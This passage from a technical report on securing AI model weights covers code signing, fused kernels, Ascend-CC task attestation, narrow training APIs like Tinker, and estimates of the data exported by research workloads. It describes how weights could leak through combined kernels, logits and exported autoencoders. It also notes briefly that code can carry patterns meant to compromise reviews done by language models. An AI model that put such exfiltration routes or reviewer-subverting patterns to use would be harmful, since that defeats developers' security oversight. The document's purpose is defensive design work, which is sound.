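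Makers of hardware security modules have moved in the same direction. According to Entrust's *CodeSafe 5 Application Authentication*, the company's older modules let any operator with access to their programming interface load code. Its current modules run only applications signed by an authenticated developer, and each module's administrator chooses which developers to allow. Signing is therefore practical on devices that protect keys, although their programs probably change less often than research code.

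The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, asks for evidence that the build tools are authentic and intact, because a compromised compiler could add a leak after the review.

### Fused kernels

Signing operations one at a time does not prevent composition attacks, in which individually harmless steps combine into a leak. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that restricting work to fused kernels, or having the accelerator verify the order of its tasks, could prevent these attacks.

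A fused kernel performs several operations as one program without exposing the intermediate results. Engineers normally fuse kernels for speed, but fusion can also protect a model's weights. In the toy example, a fused kernel could take the text x, compute h = xW, and return only the mean, 4.83. A researcher could not insert an operation between the multiplication and the average, and so could not replace h with rows of W.

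The draft calls for verifying that fused kernels do not leak data, individually or in combination. For example, one kernel might add a researcher's vector to a layer's input, and another might return the layer's output. Each might pass review alone, but together they let the researcher recover the layer's weight matrix W row by row.

Reviewers cannot check every combination of kernels by hand, since a library of 20 has 190 pairs and 8,000 possible sequences of three. They need a rule that holds for all sequences, such as allowing only a few "release" kernels to send data out of the runtime, each with a fixed output size. If each release carries 32 bits and every job makes exactly 10,000 releases, the released values reveal at most 40 KB per job, whatever the other kernels do. The defender still has to limit the total across jobs.

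An organisation can write fused kernels without help from a chip maker, though Thiergart and colleagues expect them to make its software more complex. Verifying task order on the accelerator may need new hardware features, which take years to develop. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend on an enclave in the host's CPU, whereas the draft proposes that the accelerator control them.

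### How Ascend-CC isolates the accelerator

The draft's example of task verification is Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) considers a model owner, a customer with private data and a cloud company who do not trust one another. The design treats only the accelerator as trusted, so the host's operating system, drivers and copy of PyTorch may all be hostile.

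The manufacturer embeds a secret key in each accelerator, which accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The model owner and the customer each agree a separate encryption key with the accelerator. A run then goes as follows:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and operator binaries, and the host copies them to the accelerator without being able to read them.
2. The host copies the customer's encrypted input to the accelerator and asks it to run the model.
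3. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the input and the working space.
4. The accelerator compares the tasks in its queue with the approved sequence, and aborts if they differ.
5. It decrypts the model and the input, then runs the model.
6. It encrypts the result with the customer's key, and only then lets the host copy the result out.
7. It overwrites the old input with zeros before the host can send the next one.

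The accelerator waits for its memory manager to confirm that the host is locked out before it starts decrypting the weights, because the host could read any weights decrypted earlier. The accelerator also blocks debugging commands, some of which can inspect its memory.

### How the accelerator attests a task sequence

Each task in the accelerator's queue includes the address of the operator binary to run. Ascend-CC uses message authentication codes to detect tasks that a hostile host has added or altered. Only a party with the shared secret key can create or check these codes.

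In Dhar and colleagues' matrix example, the model has three binaries, the last of which copies the answer out. In slightly simplified form, the check works like this:

1. The model owner computes a tag over the three binaries in order, and sends it to the customer.
2. The host places the binaries at three addresses, say 10, 20 and 30, and reports the addresses to the customer.
3. The customer computes one tag over the list of addresses and another over the model owner's tag. The host passes both to the accelerator.
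4. The accelerator reads the addresses from the actual queue and recomputes the first tag. If the host has added a second copy-out task, the list might be 10, 30, 20, 30. The tags then differ, and the accelerator aborts.
5. The accelerator decrypts the binaries at those addresses and recomputes the tags over their contents. This catches a host that kept the right addresses but put a different program at one of them.

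Only after these checks does the accelerator decrypt the weights.

In Dhar and colleagues' protocol, the tags cover the operators and their order but not the operand addresses, which each task also contains. Separate memory rules prevent the host from directly copying out the model or the input. A defender who adapted the method for graph submission would need to include the operands in the approved sequence.

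### Measured cost and remaining threats

Dhar and colleagues built Ascend-CC by modifying the accelerator's firmware and supporting software, without changing the hardware. They measured how much longer each model took to process an input.

| Model | Weights | Input length | Increase in run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 50 tokens | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 100 tokens | 13.74% |
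| GPT-Neo | 125 million | About 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama 3 ChatQA | 8 billion | About 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |

Encryption and memory locking take little time compared with running a large model, so the relative overhead falls as the model or the input grows. Loading GPT-Neo took 50% to 71% longer, but the model is loaded only once per session.

All of these models fit on one accelerator, and the tests processed one input at a time. A model with 70 billion weights was too large for the chip. The measurements therefore give little indication of the overhead for a leading model spread across many accelerators, which must also protect the data they exchange.

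Dhar and colleagues give an informal security analysis, not a proof. They exclude side-channel attacks and attempts to steal a model by sending it many queries. They suggest that model owners counter such queries with operators that add noise or refuse service after a set number of requests. Attestation would stop the host from removing those operators.

Ascend-CC also addresses a dishonest model owner whose operators copy the customer's data into the output. It encrypts the output with the customer's key, so the operators can still copy the data but the model owner cannot read it. This defence fails in graph submission, where the researcher both writes the graph and receives the output.

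Like other checks for tampering, attestation shows which graph ran, but not that the graph is harmless. A reviewer, never the researcher, must therefore approve the sequence and hold the key that creates the tags. Attestation can then ensure that the accelerator runs what the reviewer approved.

### Tinker

Thinking Machines' Tinker shows how much researchers can do with a short list of approved operations. InfoQ (2025) described it as a set of low-level building blocks that developers can combine into new training methods. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the user writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer, and the company's servers do the calculations that need the model. The loop relies mainly on a few calls.

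| Call | What the server does | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Runs the model on the user's data and computes gradients | The loss and output tensors |
| `optim_step` | Uses the gradients to update the weights | A response when the update finishes |
| `sample` | Generates text with the trained model | The text |
| `save_state` | Stores the trained weights | The location of the saved copy |

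The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, users choose a loss by name from a predetermined list. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* lists gradients among the results of `forward_backward`. A defender with secret weights would have to withhold these gradients, because they can reveal the weights directly.

Users who need a different loss can write their own, and Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how Tinker supports this without sending the function to the server. The server runs the model and returns the log-probability ℓᵢ that it gives each target token. The user's computer calculates the loss L from these numbers, and also calculates how much L changes with each of them:

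gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ

It sends the gᵢ back. The server then runs the model again with a standard loss,

S = Σ gᵢℓᵢ

in which it treats each gᵢ as a constant. By the chain rule, S has the same gradient with respect to the weights as L.

Suppose the user's loss is ℓ₁² + ℓ₂², where the log-probabilities are ℓ₁ = −1 and ℓ₂ = −2. Then g₁ = −2 and g₂ = −4, so the server uses the loss −2ℓ₁ − 4ℓ₂. The two losses have different values, 5 and 10, but change the weights identically. This method needs 1.5 times the computation of a built-in loss and can take up to three times as long.

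This can replace a callback, because researchers can invent losses while the server runs only operations it already supports. The server also sends out far less data than it would by returning activations. But users can request log-probabilities for several candidate tokens at each position, and Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's final layer from this kind of information. A defender would need to limit the number of candidates and the total number of requests.

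Tinker has since added an option to run custom losses on the server in a single pass, which avoids the extra computation. The *TrainingClient* reference does not explain how Thinking Machines vets or confines these losses. Any fixed interface is likely to face similar pressure to allow custom code near the model, where it runs faster.

Thinking Machines did not design Tinker to keep weights secret from its users. The base models are open-weight, and users can download the weights they have trained. Tinker is therefore evidence that people can do useful training through a narrow interface, but not that the interface would prevent weight theft. A defender would at least have to remove the export functions.

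Other companies offer similar interfaces. Fireworks AI also runs custom losses on the user's machine, using log-probabilities from its servers. Together AI's *API Reference* and the documentation for Baseten's Loops service list the same basic training operations. This suggests that a few operations are enough for much commercial fine-tuning, but the evidence is not independent, because Fireworks uses Tinker's own software and Baseten's calls have the same names as Tinker's.

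### Which callbacks can become built-in operations

Many common callbacks do not need arbitrary code beside the model.

| Use of callbacks | Replacement | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | A built-in summary of a tensor | No view of individual values |
| Metrics | Built-in measurements of training | New metrics need approval |
| Missing numerical functions | A reviewed library routine, or a formula made from existing operations | Delay or slower calculation |
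| Data loading | A trusted loader that supplies data as graph inputs | No custom loading code beside the model |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | A program on another machine that exchanges text and rewards with the runtime | Extra waiting time |

Researchers often print a tensor to find out why a calculation failed. A built-in summary could report its shape, mean and range, and whether it contains invalid numbers, which would be enough to locate many faults.

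Metrics are the easiest to replace, since most training runs use the same ones. AgentScope documents a training server with a Tinker-like API that automatically returns the loss, the size of the gradient and the size of each weight update. Each metric is a single number, so a defender can easily limit how much it reveals. Trusted code should calculate these metrics instead of the researcher's graph.

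If the framework lacks a numerical function, such as the eigenvalue calculation in JAX's older documentation, reviewers could approve one routine for everyone to use. They would have to check it for memory errors as well as leaks, because it would run inside the trusted runtime. Some custom operators need no new routine because the framework already provides the operations they use. JAX's example of root-mean-square normalisation, for instance, uses only squaring, averaging, addition, a square root and division.

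Data loading mostly moves information towards the model. A trusted loader can read prepared files and pass their contents to the graph as ordinary inputs, so no tensor has to leave it. Researchers can still prepare the files beforehand with their own code, on a machine without the weights.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its actions in an environment, such as a game or a programming task with automatic tests. Environments are too varied to put on an approved list, but many need only the model's text. In Tinker, the environment runs in the user's own training loop, outside the servers that hold the model. A defender could copy this arrangement, but the trusted runtime would have to generate the text from an approved model graph, because a researcher's graph could encode weights in the tokens it output.

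Open-ended study of activations is the hardest use of callbacks to replace. A researcher may not know which calculation will be informative until seeing the previous result, so reviewers cannot prepare the right operation in advance.

### The cost of review

The main objection to approved operations is that review would slow research too much. Suppose a researcher tries eight ideas a day, each based on the result of the last. If every idea needs a review that takes one day, the researcher can try five ideas in a working week instead of 40.

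Supporters of a fixed library can reply that reviewers approve each operation once, and researchers then reuse it with different texts, layers and training settings. Only experiments that need a new operation have to wait for approval. But reviewers must also limit each operation's settings, such as the position that a slicing operation reads from.

No published study has measured what share of experiments such a library would cover. The best evidence is that people use Tinker-style services for fine-tuning, and the judgement in the LessWrong post on Tinker that most machine learning research could use this kind of interface. A library can grow with demand. For example, Thinking Machines invites users to report custom losses that others might find useful, and offers to add them to the built-in list.

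Language models could speed up reviews, but they give the adversary another target. Thiergart and colleagues warn that code can contain patterns designed to compromise reviews by language models. A language model's approval would need to be backed by other checks before anyone signed the code.

The case for a fixed library is weakest for research on model internals. The services above mainly support training and text generation, and the enclave design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover interpretability research. Approving NNsight's basic operations one by one would still allow attacks that combine them.

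Thiergart and colleagues share this doubt. Their open questions include whether task-sequence attestation and fused kernels are feasible for interpretability, as well as for training, fine-tuning and inference, and whether accelerators with the required security features will be available in time for deployment. The task force wants leading developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

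The draft allows work on lower-risk models outside the weight enclaves. Researchers could develop an interpretability method on those models, as they could with sealed callbacks, and submit only the finished version for review. They would still have to wait for another review whenever the protected model behaved differently and they needed a new method to find out why.

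## How much data research callbacks need

A cap on outgoing data works well if ordinary research sends out little data compared with the size of the model. If research sends out as much data as a theft would, any cap low enough to protect the weights would also stop research. No AI developer appears to have published a count of its callback traffic, but reports on individual training runs give enough detail to estimate the volume of four common workloads.

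The first three estimates below use a training run described in *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026). The run used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to fix software bugs. The model's 180 billion weights, which include a large lookup table, take up 360 GB at two bytes each. A training step took 22.4 minutes on average, so the run completed about 64 steps per day.

Suppose this model were secret and a thief could compress it fourfold, to 90 GB. By the transfer-time formula, a defender would have to cap outgoing data at about 123 MB per day to make the theft take two years.

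### Loss values and per-layer statistics

A loss value is one number, usually four bytes long. Logging it at every step sends out 257 bytes per day. At that rate, sending 90 GB would take about 960,000 years.

Per-layer statistics are larger but still small. Ten four-byte numbers for each of the model's 48 layers, such as the mean and range of the activations, take up 1,920 bytes per step. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains 512 small sub-networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers monitor how many tokens each expert receives, because an uneven load slows the model down. These counts add 98 KB per step, which brings the total to about 100 KB per step, or 6.4 MB per day.

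One job of this kind fits easily under the cap of 123 MB per day, but 20 running at once on the same model would exceed it. The expert counts cause the excess, and a summary can replace them. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) logged the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average load. If four experts receive 30, 10, 10 and 10 tokens, the average is 15 and the result is 1. Sending this number for each layer instead of the 512 counts reduces each job's traffic to 136 KB per day, so about 900 jobs could share the cap.

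### Tokens and rewards for reinforcement learning

If a reinforcement-learning environment is outside the protected area, only the model's text counts as outgoing data. The rewards are incoming data, and they total only about 4 KB for the 1,024 attempts in each of Yao and He's steps.

The model in Yao and He's run generated 17,100 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 92 MB per step and 5.9 GB per day, or 48 times the cap. A cap high enough to permit this traffic would let 90 GB leave in 15 days. The model's vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens needs only 18 bits per token, but that encoding still produces 3.3 GB per day, far above the cap. Sending only the model's commands, without its reasoning, could reduce the traffic further, but Yao and He do not report how the tokens divide between the two.

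A training run by Senghaas and colleagues gives a rough upper bound for another model, which has 106 billion weights. Each step took about 25 minutes and used 4,096 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens each. If every attempt had reached that limit, the tokens would have taken up 62 GB per day, or 29% of the size of the weights. The true figure is lower because many attempts stop early and the limit also covers text sent to the model.

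The design of the interface can affect the volume of data more than the number of tokens does. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *RollArt* that one exchange between a model and its environment typically carries a few kilobytes to a few megabytes. Their software-engineering tasks take 30 to 50 turns. With 1,024 attempts, 50 turns each and 1 MB per turn, a step would move 51 GB, more than 500 times the volume of the tokens in Yao and He's run. Much of this would be observations sent to the model, so a defender should count the data moving in each direction separately. A defender should also avoid resending the conversation's history at each turn.

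Traffic can grow as fast as the model. If a developer trains a model ten times the size on 100 times as many chips, and each chip generates a tenth as many tokens, both the weights and the daily traffic grow tenfold and the ratio stays at 1 to 61. The draft SL5 standard assumes that the model is much larger than the necessary outputs, and this assumption is therefore weak for reinforcement learning with an outside environment.

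### Training traffic that has to stay inside

The token estimate also assumes that the trainer, the software that updates the weights, runs inside the protected area, because it needs much more than text. Yao and He found that two implementations of their model often sent the same token to different experts. In their offline measurements, this explained about 96% of the mismatch between the text-generation software and the trainer. To correct this, the servers that generated text also recorded every choice of expert and sent the records to the trainer. The records take up 960 bytes per token, or 1.4 TB per day for the generated tokens alone, which is about four times the size of the weights.

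Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's predictions, has a similar problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, a full prediction takes 200 KB for each position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes storing the teacher model's last hidden vector instead and recalculating the scores as needed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method for sending data between machines. A vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes 16 KB, which is still 4,096 times the size of a four-byte token. The receiving machine also needs a copy of the teacher's final layer, so this method exports some weights by design.

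After each update, the trainer has to send the new weights to the servers that generate text. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that for a model with 671 billion weights, sending all the weights takes 1,342 GB and sending only the changed ones takes about 31 GB. Any data cap low enough to protect the model would block both transfers.

### Activations for interpretability tools

The largest workload is collecting activations to train sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's first large collection of these autoencoders, which covered three models from Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models. The project saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million GB) of activations. The three models have about 39 billion weights in total, which take up 77 GB at two bytes each, so the activations were about 290,000 times as large as the weights.

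Much of this volume came from recording three points in almost every layer and storing each number in four bytes. But even one point in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model took about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, roughly 6,000 times the model's size. Lieberum and colleagues stored the data because keeping it for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating it again. Training one autoencoder at full speed required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. At that speed, a link would carry as much data as the whole model contains every 17 seconds.

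Its larger successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covered the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. The five models together take up about 89 GB, so the stored data was about 1.2 million times as large.

The ratio is much lower for a single layer of a very large model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. For one layer and 3 billion tokens, the activations took up about 33 TB after compression. That is 16 times the size of the model at two bytes per weight, or 66 times at 4 bits per weight. Ten machines with eight GPUs each could collect the activations in six hours.

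Goodfire, an interpretability company, reached that speed by modifying the software that runs the model. The added code copies each activation to spare GPU memory, and a separate thread moves it to the host while the model keeps running. A simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same machines. Researchers who need this much data will therefore want their capture code inside the trusted runtime, where a defender would have to review it.

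Some studies of activations are smaller. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents sparse autoencoders for the Qwen models, compares test questions by reading the activation at each question's last token. In the 27-billion-weight model, that vector is 10 KB, so 10,000 questions produce about 100 MB. If an autoencoder inside the protected area first reduced each vector to a list of its 50 active components, the result would be about 2 MB.

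### The workloads compared

The first three rows use Yao and He's run and the 360 GB model. The last row uses Goodfire's job, with a 2 TB model and 4,096 tokens per step, the batch size Lieberum and colleagues used to train their autoencoders.

| Workload | Per step | Per day | Daily data to weights | Defences that leave the work possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss value | 4 bytes | 257 bytes | 1 to 1.4 billion | Built-in metric; low cap; sealed process with delayed release |
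| Per-layer statistics | 100 KB | 6.4 MB | 1 to 56,000 | Built-in metrics; low cap shared among jobs; sealed process with delayed release |
| Tokens for an environment | 92 MB | 5.9 GB | 1 to 61 | Approved model graph with a high cap; environment inside the protected area |
| Activations from one layer | 45 MB | 33 TB | 16 to 1 | Sealed callback or approved training code inside the protected area, with a small export |

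Restricting activations to approved points would not reduce the data in the last row, because Goodfire already read activations from only one point. Information-flow analysis does not distinguish between the rows, because all four outputs depend on the weights.

### Moving the heavy work inside

If the environment runs inside the protected area, the model's text no longer has to leave, and the researcher might receive only average rewards and a few sample conversations. This takes a lot of ordinary computing next to the model. Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once to test code the model wrote, and kept over 20,000 prepared software images for repair tasks. Another of their environments uses a web search engine, which cannot move inside, so its queries still have to leave, although they are short.

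Programming environments are harder to reconcile with the rule in *Isolation of System Components* that weight enclaves run only authorised software, because they run whatever code the model has just written. A defender could put the sandboxes in a neighbouring protected area with no direct access to weights. The full volume of text would then cross an internal boundary, but the defender could set a much lower limit on data leaving the facility.

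For interpretability, the draft standard already places the work inside the enclave. The 33 TB of activations can stay there, and the researcher exports only the finished autoencoder. This reduces the traffic, but the tool is not small. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x of n numbers into a longer list f, in which most of the M entries are zero, and then reconstructs x:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

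Here σ sets most entries to zero. The two matrices hold 2nM numbers. For the 27-billion-weight Qwen model, n is 5,120 and M is 81,920, so one autoencoder has about 839 million numbers and takes 1.7 GB. A set for all 64 layers takes 107 GB, twice as much as the model. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind trained more than a trillion parameters to study models with 44 billion weights in total.

Under a cap that would delay the theft of the Qwen model for two years, exporting the autoencoder for one layer would take about three months. A researcher who wrote the training code could also make it fill the file with model weights instead of a working autoencoder. Using approved training code would prevent that and still let the researcher choose the layer, the text and the value of M.

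### What an honest tool reveals

A sparse autoencoder trained only for its stated purpose describes the directions that a model uses to represent information at one point in the network. It does not compute what the next layer does with those directions, so it is not a working copy of any part of the model. It could still help a thief who has other data, but no published study appears to measure how much it would help.

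Transcoders are riskier. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that a transcoder takes the input to a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and learns to approximate the MLP's output. Many of their transcoders also include a matrix that maps the input directly to the output, to capture the linear part of the calculation. A transcoder for every layer would give the recipient an approximate replacement for all the model's MLPs, but not for the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

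Researchers can judge tools such as transcoders by inserting them into the model and measuring how much its predictions worsen. A defender could run the same test before approving an export. If the model still works well with transcoders in place of its MLPs, the export contains a functional copy of those MLPs, even though none of the numbers match the original weights.

Smaller exports are often enough. A 100-byte description of each component in one Qwen autoencoder would take up about 8 MB, compared with 1.7 GB for the autoencoder itself. The autoencoder can also stay inside the runtime while researchers refer to its components by number. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing component 6159 stopped this. To repeat the edit, a researcher would need to send the runtime only the component's number and how strongly to suppress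 it. The defender would still have to limit such edits, because a researcher who combines them with activation readings may be able to recover weights.

### Missing measurements

The most important missing figure is a leading AI developer's callback traffic, broken down by job and destination. The closest public evidence is a second-hand report in *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company's interpretability team had to shuffle petabytes of data. This suggests that the largest jobs resemble Gemma Scope, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much of the data crossed a boundary where a defender would want to cap traffic.

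If a developer found that nearly all its callbacks send losses and statistics, it could replace them with built-in metrics and set a cap of around 100 MB per day. If a few interpretability teams produced most of the traffic, it could give them a sealed area next to the model and keep the low cap for everyone else. If exploratory work on activations were widespread, the developer would need to provide such an area for most of its researchers, which would be more expensive.

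A developer would also need to know how much of the exported data researchers use. Lieberum and colleagues kept activations partly to retrain autoencoders with different settings, which is a reason to store activations near the model but not to send them elsewhere. If most exported tensors end up as a chart or a score, researchers would lose little by calculating those results inside the protected area. If researchers often return to the raw data with new questions, they would need to run new code there.
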